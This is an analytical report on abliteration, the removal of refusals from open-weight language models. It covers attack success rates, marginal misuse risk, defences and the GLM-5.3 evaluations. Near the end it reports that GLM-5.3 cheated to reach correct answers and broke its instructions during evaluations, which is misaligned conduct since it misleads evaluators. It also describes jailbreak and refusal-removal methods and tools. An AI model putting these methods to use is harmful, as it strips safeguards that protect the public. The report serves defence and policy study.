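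The result on optimism is fairly convincing because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. Another written prediction, about how often the models would express low confidence, was wrong. Fafuła also discarded a complete set of results after discovering that one downloaded model came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions. The effects of that template could have been mistaken for effects of abliteration.

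Both abliterated models came from the same uploader, and predicting share prices is only one task, so other edited models may behave differently. If they do become overoptimistic, an attack success rate won't measure that.

### Other ways to measure danger

StrongREJECT's approach was a clear improvement on word lists in 2024, and researchers still use it. But a general-purpose language model acting as the judge may rate a detailed but false answer as convincing, particularly on a subject that requires expert knowledge. The approach's accuracy may also change if researchers use a different model as the judge. Nguyen and colleagues did this and acknowledge that the original accuracy checks don't apply to their version.

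*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. The headline estimates for four hosted models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. The upper figure is a minimum because FAR.AI didn't find such a jailbreak for every model.

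The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a success rate because readers can compare it with what different attackers could afford. But the estimates assume that the attacker uses FAR.AI's tools, and experts may find more jailbreaks than the low-effort attacker in its headline figures. FAR.AI also warns that withstanding these attacks doesn't certify a model as secure. A low cost means that a jailbreak is easy to find, but it doesn't measure how much damage the model's answers could do.

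This measure would be less useful for abliteration. The edit costs very little and people can download many edited models for free, so you can't tell much from differences in price about who can carry out the attack. It would be more useful to ask whether the edited model can do anything dangerous.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting several measures separately, including how fully a model complies, how severe the harm could be, what the attack costs and how much the results depend on the set-up. A single combined score, though convenient, could hide a rare and catastrophic risk behind many minor ones.

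Papers on abliteration could make their scores more informative without a new measure. They could report harmful answers from the original model as well as the edited one, and test whether a sample of those answers would work. Testing answers on dangerous subjects would require experts and secure handling, so it may be realistic only for harmless substitutes or tasks such as the coding test by Carleo and colleagues.

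Checking the judges would be easier. Young recommends that people label about 100 responses where the judges disagree and about 50 where they agree, for each pair of models. If the error rate among the disagreements were near 10%, the sample of 100 would estimate it to within about six percentage points. Young also recommends at least two seeds for each model and method. The larger models in the 2026 study had neither check, so their scores are still provisional.

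## Whether publication helps people who misuse open models

An attack success rate is poor evidence of how much harm an edited model could do, but a paper that reports one might still make it easier for someone to get such a model and misuse it. The paper can make it more widely known that refusals are removable, describe an easier way to remove them, or come with a program that automates the removal or a finished model to download. The success rate itself often helps that person less than the rest of the paper does.

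### Comparing a paper with what people already had

In each case, what matters is the marginal risk, which depends on what people could already do. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) defines the concept for US policy. In it, an agency of the Commerce Department considered whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

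- The risk is greater when a model's weights are public than when they are closed.
- It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technologies, such as search engines.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that are already public.

The same comparisons apply to a paper about removing refusals. The paper gives little help to someone who could get the same answer from a search engine, or from a hosted model with a simple jailbreak. The third comparison is with the methods, tools and edited models already online, and there are so many of these that a new paper usually has the most trouble improving on them.

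NTIA also warned that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to distribute another that is equally unsafe. So evidence that something similar is already public can show that the added risk is small, but it doesn't prove that publishing is a good idea.

The agency also faced a timing problem. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so evidence of a risk may arrive too late to prevent it. In 2024 the agency concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. Papers have the same timing problem, since nobody can measure what a paper adds until people have read it.

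The definition's size cutoff fits this subject badly. NTIA left out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which it acknowledged as a limitation. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of modified models on Hugging Face, found that the most common size was about 8.1 billion.

### How a finding became a download

The idea of removing refusals was public well before the 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. The online post *what does abliteration actually cost* describes a 2023 chat model that its maker had retrained on conversations with the refusals removed. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced how "uncensored" models on Hugging Face descend from one another. They found that the monthly number of new ones began to climb in April 2023, rising from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025.

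A new paper adds almost nothing to the idea of removing refusals. In 2023, a published score might have convinced a doubtful reader that the idea worked, but that reader can now download an edited model and find out in a few minutes.

The abliteration method in the 2024 paper mostly made removing refusals more convenient, since retraining already worked. Lin and colleagues tested samples of retrained and abliterated models, and both kinds produced far more harmful content than the original models.

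The scores in the 2024 paper probably mattered too, though less than the method. They showed that one simple edit worked on many different models, which a programmer would want to know when deciding whether to turn the finding into software.

One programmer packaged the finding into a reusable code library, and another person wrote a guide. By March 2025, Lin and colleagues could identify 548 abliterated models. The uploaders of 180 of them said which script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. At least in that group, most people were using someone else's program and didn't need to work from the paper.

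Later tools automated the process. In *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026), the technology chief of the security company Alice reports that Heretic had 17,800 stars on GitHub by April 2026, with most of the growth since February. A star is only a bookmark, and some of the people who starred Heretic were presumably researchers or curious onlookers. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist and that anyone with a $400 laptop could now do it. Alice sells protection against this kind of threat, so it has a reason to make the change sound dramatic.

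The tool became popular more than a year and a half after the 2024 paper appeared, so anyone who checked for harm in the paper's first few months would have missed most of its influence.

A published success rate is of limited use to someone building a tool to remove refusals, because an automated tool produces its own scores by trying many edits and counting the refusals after each. The tool does need a set of test requests and a way to recognise refusals, and researchers have published plenty of both. These test sets and detection methods may therefore help toolmakers more than the success rates do.

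People who download a model with its refusals already removed don't need a paper, a method or a tool. Others may not even need to download a model, because companies now advertise abliteration as a service (Samuel Hunter and Hughes, 2026, *The AI Threat We’re Not Talking About*). Abliteration.ai introduced a cheaper version of its unrestricted AI in October 2026 (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’*).

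At this stage, scores appear mostly as advertising. Stokel-Walker found an uploader who claimed that an edited model refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure came from the uploader's own tests, not an academic paper. Such claims can be wrong, as Young found when checking one toolmaker's figure. An accurate published score might therefore help a misuser avoid a bad product, or persuade them that removing refusals is harder than advertised.

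### What the model counts leave out

The number of modified models has grown a lot, but the published counts measure different things.

| Count | Date | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2025 | Models that lack working safeguards, whatever the reason | 11,598 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | Repositories with any of a long list of keywords | 8,608 |
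| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" | Over 6,500 |

The two figures from NPR, which show a tenfold rise, are the best evidence of growth because they at least describe the same kind of model. Hugging Face as a whole grew much more slowly. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the number of models on the site almost doubled in 2025, to more than two million.

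The July figure covers three labels and NPR's covers one, so the difference between them doesn't show that another 500 models were added in two months. *Nebezpečí abliterované AI* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026), a Czech blog's AI-assisted summary of the article by Hunter and Hughes, puts the total even higher, at more than 12,000. The summary doesn't explain what that total includes, so it deserves little weight.

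About three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers. If the same share applied to NPR's 6,000, they would come from about 1,500 distinct models. The copies let more people run these models, but counting them overstates how often someone has decided to remove a model's refusals.

A broad definition can also include models that nobody modified. The most downloaded entry on Lin and colleagues' list, with about 20 million downloads, is a base model that never had any safeguards. Labeling a model as modified also doesn't guarantee that the edit worked. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* tested 20 modified models, which complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified ones.

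Download counts are a slightly better measure of use. The 8,608 repositories in that survey had about 43 million downloads in total, though figures were missing for nearly a tenth of them. By comparison, a single popular, unmodified model had 38 million. Hugging Face doesn't publish the number of separate users, and one person may download the same model repeatedly, for example each time they start a new rented computer.

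Models from twenty accounts received almost 86% of the downloads, and many of the other repositories had hardly any. This is normal for Hugging Face, where about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads.

In other ways the counts are too low, because they leave out models whose names don't reveal the edit, copies on other sites, and edited models that people never upload. As tools get easier to use, more people can make their own edited models, so public uploads may become a worse guide to how many people have one.

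Abliterated models may also be partly replacing models modified in other ways. Abliteration accounted for under 5% of the models that Lin and colleagues listed in March 2025, or very roughly a fifth excluding compressed copies. By May 2026, according to NPR, abliterated models outnumbered those whose makers had removed refusals in other ways. Some of the people who uploaded them would presumably have retrained a model instead if abliteration hadn't existed. The marginal effect of the 2024 finding is the number of uploaders who wouldn't have, which can't be worked out from these counts.

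### Evidence of actual misuse

NPR describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal, and its examples are fairly thin. In one, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack in the United States. The claim may be false, and "uncensored" could mean that the model's refusals had been removed by any method or that it never had any.

On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool called Heretic. The exchange doesn't show that the first user tried Heretic or made any calls. But a novice would plausibly find such a tool this way, without reading a paper or comparing success rates.

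In a more systematic study, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced members gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. They also confirmed that 52 web applications ran on uncensored models. Ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and 37 offered sexual role-play.

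Lin and colleagues classify all the sexual role-play as malicious, which seems too broad, since some of it may be lawful fiction for adults. They also describe users of one service who tried to get around its ban on role-play involving children, which is much more serious. Their data end in March 2025, when relatively few uncensored models were abliterated. The study is good evidence that criminals want models without refusals, but most of it concerns models that were not based on the 2024 paper.

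Terrorists have used AI in real attacks, though often without an edited model. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted a plot or an attack. One involved the deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that the non-profit found an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making. The case is evidence that AI can help terrorists, but because ChatGPT is a hosted service, it is not evidence that removing refusals from a downloaded model helps them.

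*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram has built AI into its combat and everyday operations. This doesn't show that the group uses models edited to remove refusals, and much of an armed group's everyday work wouldn't trigger a refusal anyway. In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated a first major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI's help as a future event.

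The lack of confirmed cases is only weakly reassuring, because nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. Investigators might learn of misuse only if they seized the machine. Hosted services can keep logs, so hosted models probably account for a larger share of known cases than of actual misuse.

### Asking models to help terrorists

Tech Against Terrorism has also tested how models respond to requests a terrorist might make. The first results, from July 2026, covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Two were edited models that other people had posted publicly. The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them. They gave each request a harmful purpose, no particular purpose or a research purpose, and asked it once, without a jailbreak or a follow-up question.

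The German broadcaster DW reports that the models gave usable information in response to 32% of more than 2,300 requests. They complied with 17% of requests when the user announced a harmful aim, and with 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

The two edited models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But if every model received the same number of requests, those two could account for at most about 7 of the 32 percentage points, so most of the usable answers must have come from models that still had their refusals. For many requests, then, a terrorist could have gotten a usable answer from an unedited model by giving a cover story.

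The testers also tried to measure what the models' answers added to public information. They had software search the web for what a competent person could find in a similar amount of time, then graded the difference between that and the answers. This comes closer to measuring marginal risk than an ordinary attack success rate does. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond the public information.

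In 2024 NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, offered help with such weapons beyond what was on the internet. The two findings aren't directly comparable, and one answer per model is a low standard. But models have improved a great deal since then, and an argument that relied on the 2024 finding needs new evidence. The same edit does more harm when the underlying model is more capable, even if the edit's success rate stays the same.

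The testers call their figures a lower bound because real users can rephrase a request or keep asking. It is reasonable to expect persistence to raise the success rate, but graders can also overrate answers, which would inflate the figures. The comparison was between two bodies of information, so it can't show whether a person would succeed with the model at something they would have failed at with a search engine.

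A larger round followed in October. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five of more than 130 models failed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Because one such answer among hundreds of requests was enough to fail a model, the failure rate doesn't measure the share of requests that models answered.

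Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish news story *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* contains another error. It applied the three-in-five failure rate to models whose safeguards had been removed, although that rate covered the whole group. The story also reports, more relevantly, that one small model scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 afterwards.

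That fall is large, but it mostly confirms what earlier papers had found, and it doesn't show how many terrorists use an abliterated model. Tech Against Terrorism wants safeguards where people evaluate and distribute open models, not a ban on them. It would also like developers to publish the results of abliteration tests on their own models.

### What a later paper adds

By 2026 there was a strong case that one more paper would make little difference to misuse. Young tested public edited versions of some of the models in the 2026 study, and several had lost more of their refusals than Young's own versions. Anyone who wanted to misuse those models could already get versions better suited to it than Young's.

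This reasoning holds only for models that already have a public equivalent. It also doesn't cover papers that introduce a better method, because toolmakers can add that method to their software and pass it on to people who never read research. Shevlane and Dafoe's point about readers who can use a discovery they couldn't have made applies particularly well to toolmakers, and one toolmaker can serve thousands of users.

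Scores could also save novices time by telling them what works. How much time depends on how many of the available tools work anyway. If *K* out of *N* tools work on a particular model, a person who tries them in random order will need, on average, this many attempts to find one:

(*N* + 1) ÷ (*K* + 1)

If only one of four tools works, someone trying them in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average to find it. If each attempt takes an evening, a paper that identifies the right tool saves an evening and a half. If three of the four work, the average is 1.25 attempts, and the paper saves about a quarter of an evening.

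A published comparison of methods for removing refusals helps misusers most when removal usually fails. Removal often succeeds at the moment, so a comparison probably saves them little effort. If developers learn to make refusals much harder to remove, a table showing the few methods that still work would be considerably more sensitive than the tables in today's papers. Misusers could also use low scores to rule out methods that aren't worth trying.

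Saving even a little time or effort could matter to an impulsive person who would give up after one frustrating evening. But that person is more likely to search for a model with its refusals already removed than to read a table of success rates. For someone with no technical skill, the model and the tool seem much more important than the paper, and the paper's reported success rate seems least important, though a toolmaker might rank them quite differently.

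### How to measure the effect of a score

None of this measures the effect of publishing a success rate, and no study seems to have isolated that effect. Comparing the number of uploads before and after a paper appears could mislead, as *Uncensored AI in the Wild* shows. The number of modified models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, soon after Arditi and colleagues published their finding. But several companies were also releasing new open models then, and earlier waves of growth had followed such releases too.

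A better study would compare similar methods, some published with scores and some without. Say that uploads made with a scored method rise from 20 a month to 50, while uploads made with an unscored one rise from 20 to 40. New base models would affect both, so the estimated effect of the score is the difference between the two rises:

(50 − 20) − (40 − 20) = 10 uploads a month

Authors are more likely to put a score in the abstract when a method works well, and a method that works well would spread anyway. To separate the effect of publishing scores from the effect of the method working well, a conference could randomly choose half of a set of papers and ask their authors to share detailed scores only on request. This would require many papers and the authors' agreement, and readers would still exchange figures privately.

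An experiment with volunteers would be easier. Researchers could train a small model to refuse questions about cooking, so that nobody would learn anything dangerous. They could then give people with little technical experience short descriptions of several ways to remove that refusal, and show half of them each method's success rate as well. If 40% of people removed the refusal without seeing the success rates and 60% did so after seeing them, the study would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

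Volunteers might not behave as criminals do, and an afternoon's experiment would miss any influence that scores have through toolmakers. To study that influence, researchers could check the development history of the main tools to see which papers their makers cited and whether a reported score led them to adopt or drop a method. There may be few tools to check, since the uploaders in Lin and colleagues' study named only six scripts. Researchers could also ask Weidmann, who talks openly about his work.

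## What defenders, developers and vendors gain

Researchers who publish attacks often say that attacks lead to better defences. Arditi and colleagues released their finding about the refusal direction in June 2024, and by September a team from Meta and two universities had used it to train models that were harder to attack. So defenders can use this kind of research, but it is less clear how long their defences last or whether they needed the published success rates.

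### Training a model to refuse without its usual signal

Adversarial training means attacking a model during training so that it learns to respond safely anyway. It can take a lot of computation, because the trainers have to keep searching for prompts that get past the model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found a way to do it with less computation.

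Yu and colleagues first checked whether ordinary jailbreaks also work by suppressing the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues had seen with one gibberish string on one model. Yu's team tested four kinds of jailbreak on three models, and all four moved the models' activations away from refusal. When the team restored the refusal component to its usual level, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

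If jailbreaks work this way, trainers can imitate them by removing the direction, which takes very little computation. Yu and colleagues therefore removed it while training the models to refuse harmful requests. In the squared-paper example, this often sets the arrow's height to zero during training, so the model must learn to refuse using other information about the request.

The researchers tested the models on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. For one model from 2024, the share of requests that got a harmful answer was as follows:

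| Version of the model | No attack | Refusal direction removed | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 53.3% | 42.9 points |
| After more refusal training of the ordinary kind | 4.9% | 50.8% | 45.9 points |
| After practising without the direction | 7.6% | 10.4% | 2.8 points |

The test without an attack may have used only some of the 400 requests, so the rises are approximate, but the difference is large. Ordinary refusal training made the model safer when nobody attacked it but gave almost no protection once the attack had removed the refusal direction. The new training removed most of the attack's effect. On the other two models, the attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time after the new training, down from more than 85%.

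The defence takes fairly little compute. It needed about 50% more runs of the model than ordinary refusal training, whereas an earlier method that searched for attack prompts took about 1,700 times as much compute. The model's score fell from 7.24 to 6.98 out of 10 on a conversation test and by less than a point on a general knowledge test. The model didn't refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous any more often.

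The test's main weakness is that it used the same kind of edit the models had been trained to resist. Yu and colleagues didn't test whether someone could retrain the models to stop refusing. Some gibberish strings still worked, often by getting the model to answer in another language or in slang. The researchers warn that better results could make people overconfident, and that an operator could use the same training to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not. Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, also worries about who decides what models may say.

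### Longer refusals and claims of durability

Abu Shairah and colleagues defended against abliteration by training models to explain their refusals at length. They used 10,000 examples, of which 4,289 were long refusals and the rest were ordinary helpful answers. They then attacked each model with every refusal direction they could find, which is a tougher test than trying one edit, and kept the edit that removed the most refusals while leaving most responses coherent.

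The retrained models lost about one point on a general knowledge test before anyone edited them, and their longer refusals might annoy users. The edit damaged them more than it damaged ordinary models. One lost almost five more points, and about a tenth of its responses were incoherent. This damage helps defenders because it leaves the attacker with a worse model.

The refusal figures are hard to interpret because the main judge sorted responses only into safe and unsafe, so a garbled reply could count as a refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues put the largest difference between their two judges at four points, but for one edited model the judges gave refusal rates of 96.7% and 89.3%, a gap of 7.4 points. The defence still looks much better than no defence on either figure. The abstract's claim that the defence "neutralizes the abliteration attack" is too strong for a test of one kind of edit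 on three small models.

Several defences against tampering have failed once someone searched harder for a way around them. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), a digest of MIT Technology Review's reporting, mentions a preprint that found no defence able to withstand every attack. A claim that a defence is durable therefore means little unless it comes with a list of the attacks the defence withstood and how much effort went into them. People who didn't build the defence should also get a chance to break it.

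In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can at most make this burdensome. If they are right, the amount of effort an attacker needs to succeed matters more than the success rate after a fixed amount of effort.

Both teams of defenders needed the method from the 2024 paper to train or test against it. They needed its scores much less, because each team reran the attack on its own models and measured its own baseline. The scores may have persuaded them that the attack was worth defending against, but a short statement that it worked on all 13 models might have done that too.

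Neither team reports that a developer has used its defence in a released model. Publishing the attack has led to research on defence, but it is harder to say whether it has improved the safety of any model that people download.

### Removing refusals to find the worst case

Developers can also remove a model's refusals to find out what it could do for someone who wants to cause harm. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that developers had been judging open-weight models by how often they refused unsafe prompts. This tests only the released version, which attackers can change.

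In one of their biology tests, the larger gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused to answer. Someone who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the model knew nothing about the subject or knew a great deal and declined to discuss it.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model until it refused almost nothing, and checked that it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology with a web browser and on cybersecurity with hacking challenges. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend more than a million dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

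Even after this training, the model did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below "High" risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than one open-weight rival. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

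In this study, the researchers used a near-zero refusal rate only to confirm that they had set up the test properly. They judged the danger by what the model could do once it had almost stopped refusing.

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss and chose most of the tests, so readers have some reason for caution. But Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, which might have scored higher with retraining. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which works against OpenAI's interest in releasing it.

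A developer also can't reuse the 2025 result to justify a release now. At the time, OpenAI considered all the leading models well below its High level in cybersecurity, and open models have become much better at hacking since then.

OpenAI probably did not need published work on abliteration for any of this. It used its own reinforcement learning system, described the procedure only in outline, and did not release the modified model. A published method that needs few resources would be more useful to a small developer or an outside auditor, who may not have the staff or computing power to retrain a large model.

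In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calls worst-case testing a crucial step before an open release. It also rates audits with full access to the model as one of the two most important techniques available. The researchers say these ratings are their best guesses and could change with future research.

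Tests of a model's released version can still be useful if the evaluator explains what they leave out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models it had evaluated. It added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well it resists jailbreaks. Without that caveat, a reader could easily mistake a good jailbreak score for protection against all attacks.

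### Why filtered data may outlast refusals

The other technique the UK institute rates most highly is filtering the text a model learns from. Refusal training changes what a model does with knowledge it already has, so an attacker who suppresses the refusals can reach that knowledge. If the model never learned the dangerous material, suppressing its refusals won't reveal it. The attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model, which takes data, computing and some expertise.

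Casper and colleagues point out that models get most of their core knowledge from the first stage of training, and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. This is a reason to filter dangerous material out of the training data from the start. In research by the UK institute, the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, such filtering was more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences that developers add later, and it did not significantly reduce the model's performance.

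OpenAI had a less encouraging result with gpt-oss, after roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's training data. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model without that reduction, to stop refusing. The two models then did about equally well in biology.

This isn't strong evidence against filtering, because the models differed in other ways and the comparison mostly tests whether halving the biology text makes a difference. Half of a very large amount of biology text may still be enough for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of filtering probably matter a lot, but say that developers often don't document how much data they removed.

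They also think filtering suits some dangers better than others. It seems to work when developers remove material about a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow scientific topics, and for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to answer harmful requests. It may be especially difficult in cybersecurity, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

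Filtering also has practical drawbacks. One recent method used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it removed many harmless documents. A developer may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run, and might have to start again. A model with a web browser could also look up some of the filtered information. In OpenAI's earlier work, browsing substantially improved results on its biology tests.

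An attack success rate can be very misleading about a filtered model. If the model answers every harmful request about biology but lacks the knowledge to make any answer useful, a judge that only checks for refusals would still put the success rate at 100%.

Published success rates may have helped developers by showing them that refusal training alone won't protect an open model. But a few convincing results are enough to show this, and developers learn little more about it from the hundredth paper reporting that refusals can be removed.

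### A company tests its competitor

The largest commercial interests appear when one company publishes figures about another's model, as Anthropic did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai announced the model in August 2026 but planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments. The company also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive cybersecurity functions. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, believed that no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

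On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with safeguards on. Europa Press' *Anthropic alerta de las medidas de seguridad del modelo chino GLM-5.3* (2026) put "up to 100%" in its headline, which is accurate but omits the 64% figure.

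Fasano and colleagues also measured what the model could do, which many papers on refusal don't. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises their results. On a test called ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit, meaning a working attack on a software flaw, in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because it was so good at hacking, did so in 56 of 410.

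Those figures are 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the difference of 1.5 points would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the result doesn't show that either model did better. The real margin is probably wider, because the models presumably made ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 completed 4% and Mythos Preview 6%, while two older models completed none. Even these low rates are important because the task is to take control of real software.

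The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret because Anthropic can screen requests to its hosted models, but nobody can screen requests to a downloaded model. The result is relevant to a criminal choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is better at training models to refuse. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques, so the test can't show how well Claude would resist a more persistent attacker.

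Twelve days earlier, CAISI, which doesn't sell AI models, had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, describing it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular also tested the model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it succeeded at some multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in separate evaluations. Cheating can inflate a capability score, so evaluators need to check how a model reached its answers.

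Some evidence about other open models is more reassuring. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the US and UK government institutes tested a model called Kimi K3 in July. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. This suggests that open models aren't all equally dangerous, but it doesn't contradict the findings about GLM-5.3, a different and newer model.

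### Who benefits from the numbers

Anthropic benefits if customers and governments conclude that powerful models are safer behind a company's controls. *Media Monitor* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that open models usually cost less and trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a company that charges for access to a closed model has a lot to lose if its customers switch. The comparison with Mythos Preview is also good publicity for Anthropic, because Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, used Anthropic's own model as the standard for a dangerous hacker.

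Z.ai benefits from high capability figures as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at the launch, Z.ai advertised a score of 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, which put GLM-5.3 ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had a reason to say that GLM-5.3 was good at hacking, one to sell it and the other to warn about it, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. CAISI's assessment is more useful because CAISI has no model to sell, though the US government has its own rivalry with China.

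Supporters of open models have interests too. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. Nvidia sells chips that people use to run AI models, including open ones, so wider use of open models would probably help its business.

Security firms gain when a published score convinces customers they have a problem. Alice and CrowdStrike, whose leaders have warned about edited models, both sell protection. A company that publishes an evaluation also advertises its own expertise. But these incentives don't always lead firms to issue warnings. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading US models at some cybersecurity work. Graphistry said it was the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier. A firm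 that uses AI in its own products can gain from a cheap and capable model.

Companies that sell access to models without refusals, such as Abliteration.ai, can both gain and lose from publication. An academic paper that reports a high success rate gives them free evidence that their kind of product works, but their customers may also learn from it how to make the product themselves. These sellers would probably benefit most if everyone knew that refusals could be removed but found the work tedious.

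Researchers gain publications and citations. A high success rate is a memorable result for an attack paper, as is a large fall in that rate for a defence paper. It is unclear how much a high score adds to a paper's citations. Each attack creates an opening for a defence, which then creates an opening for a stronger attack, a cycle that Abu Shairah and colleagues call "a cat-and-mouse game". Both sides can make progress this way, but both also have an incentive to choose the test that makes their own method look best.

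### Open models in the hands of defenders

Z.ai responded to concerns about GLM-5.3 by arguing that cyber-defence tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, not just the partners of a few large companies. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Mythos Preview, giving it first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is an impressive result, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may never be given access.

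The best example in favour of open models is the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff relied on one to analyse the attack. According to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk*, their questions had set off the security filters on closed models. Safeguards that stop an attacker can also stop someone trying to understand an attack. Closed models can do harm too, since OpenAI's own AI agents had carried out the break-in.

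Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders; the disagreement is over whether attackers gain more. Defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own software, but they must also fix the flaws and get people to install the fixes, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Small security teams may also lack the time to run a large model well. Neither side of the disagreement has measured who gains more.

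Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. That argument could justify an open release even if attackers gained slightly more than defenders. It is a much weaker justification for publishing an attack's success rate, since people can download and study open models whether or not anyone publishes that figure.

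### Weighing a finding from an interested party

A result can be true even if the company reporting it benefits from it. Anthropic may be right about GLM-5.3, and competitors sometimes have the strongest motive to look for a real problem. Dismissing every figure from a company would leave outsiders with very little evidence, because the companies have most of the computing power and many of the experts.

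Findings that go against a publisher's interest deserve extra weight. OpenAI reported that reducing the biology in its training data had no clear effect, although it had relied on that reduction as a safety measure. Yu and colleagues published examples of attacks that beat their own defence. Anthropic's claim that its attacks failed against Claude needs more checking, because it favours Anthropic and rests on the company's own tests. An outside evaluator could try the same techniques on both models and publish the results for each, with the original refusal rates and a margin of error.

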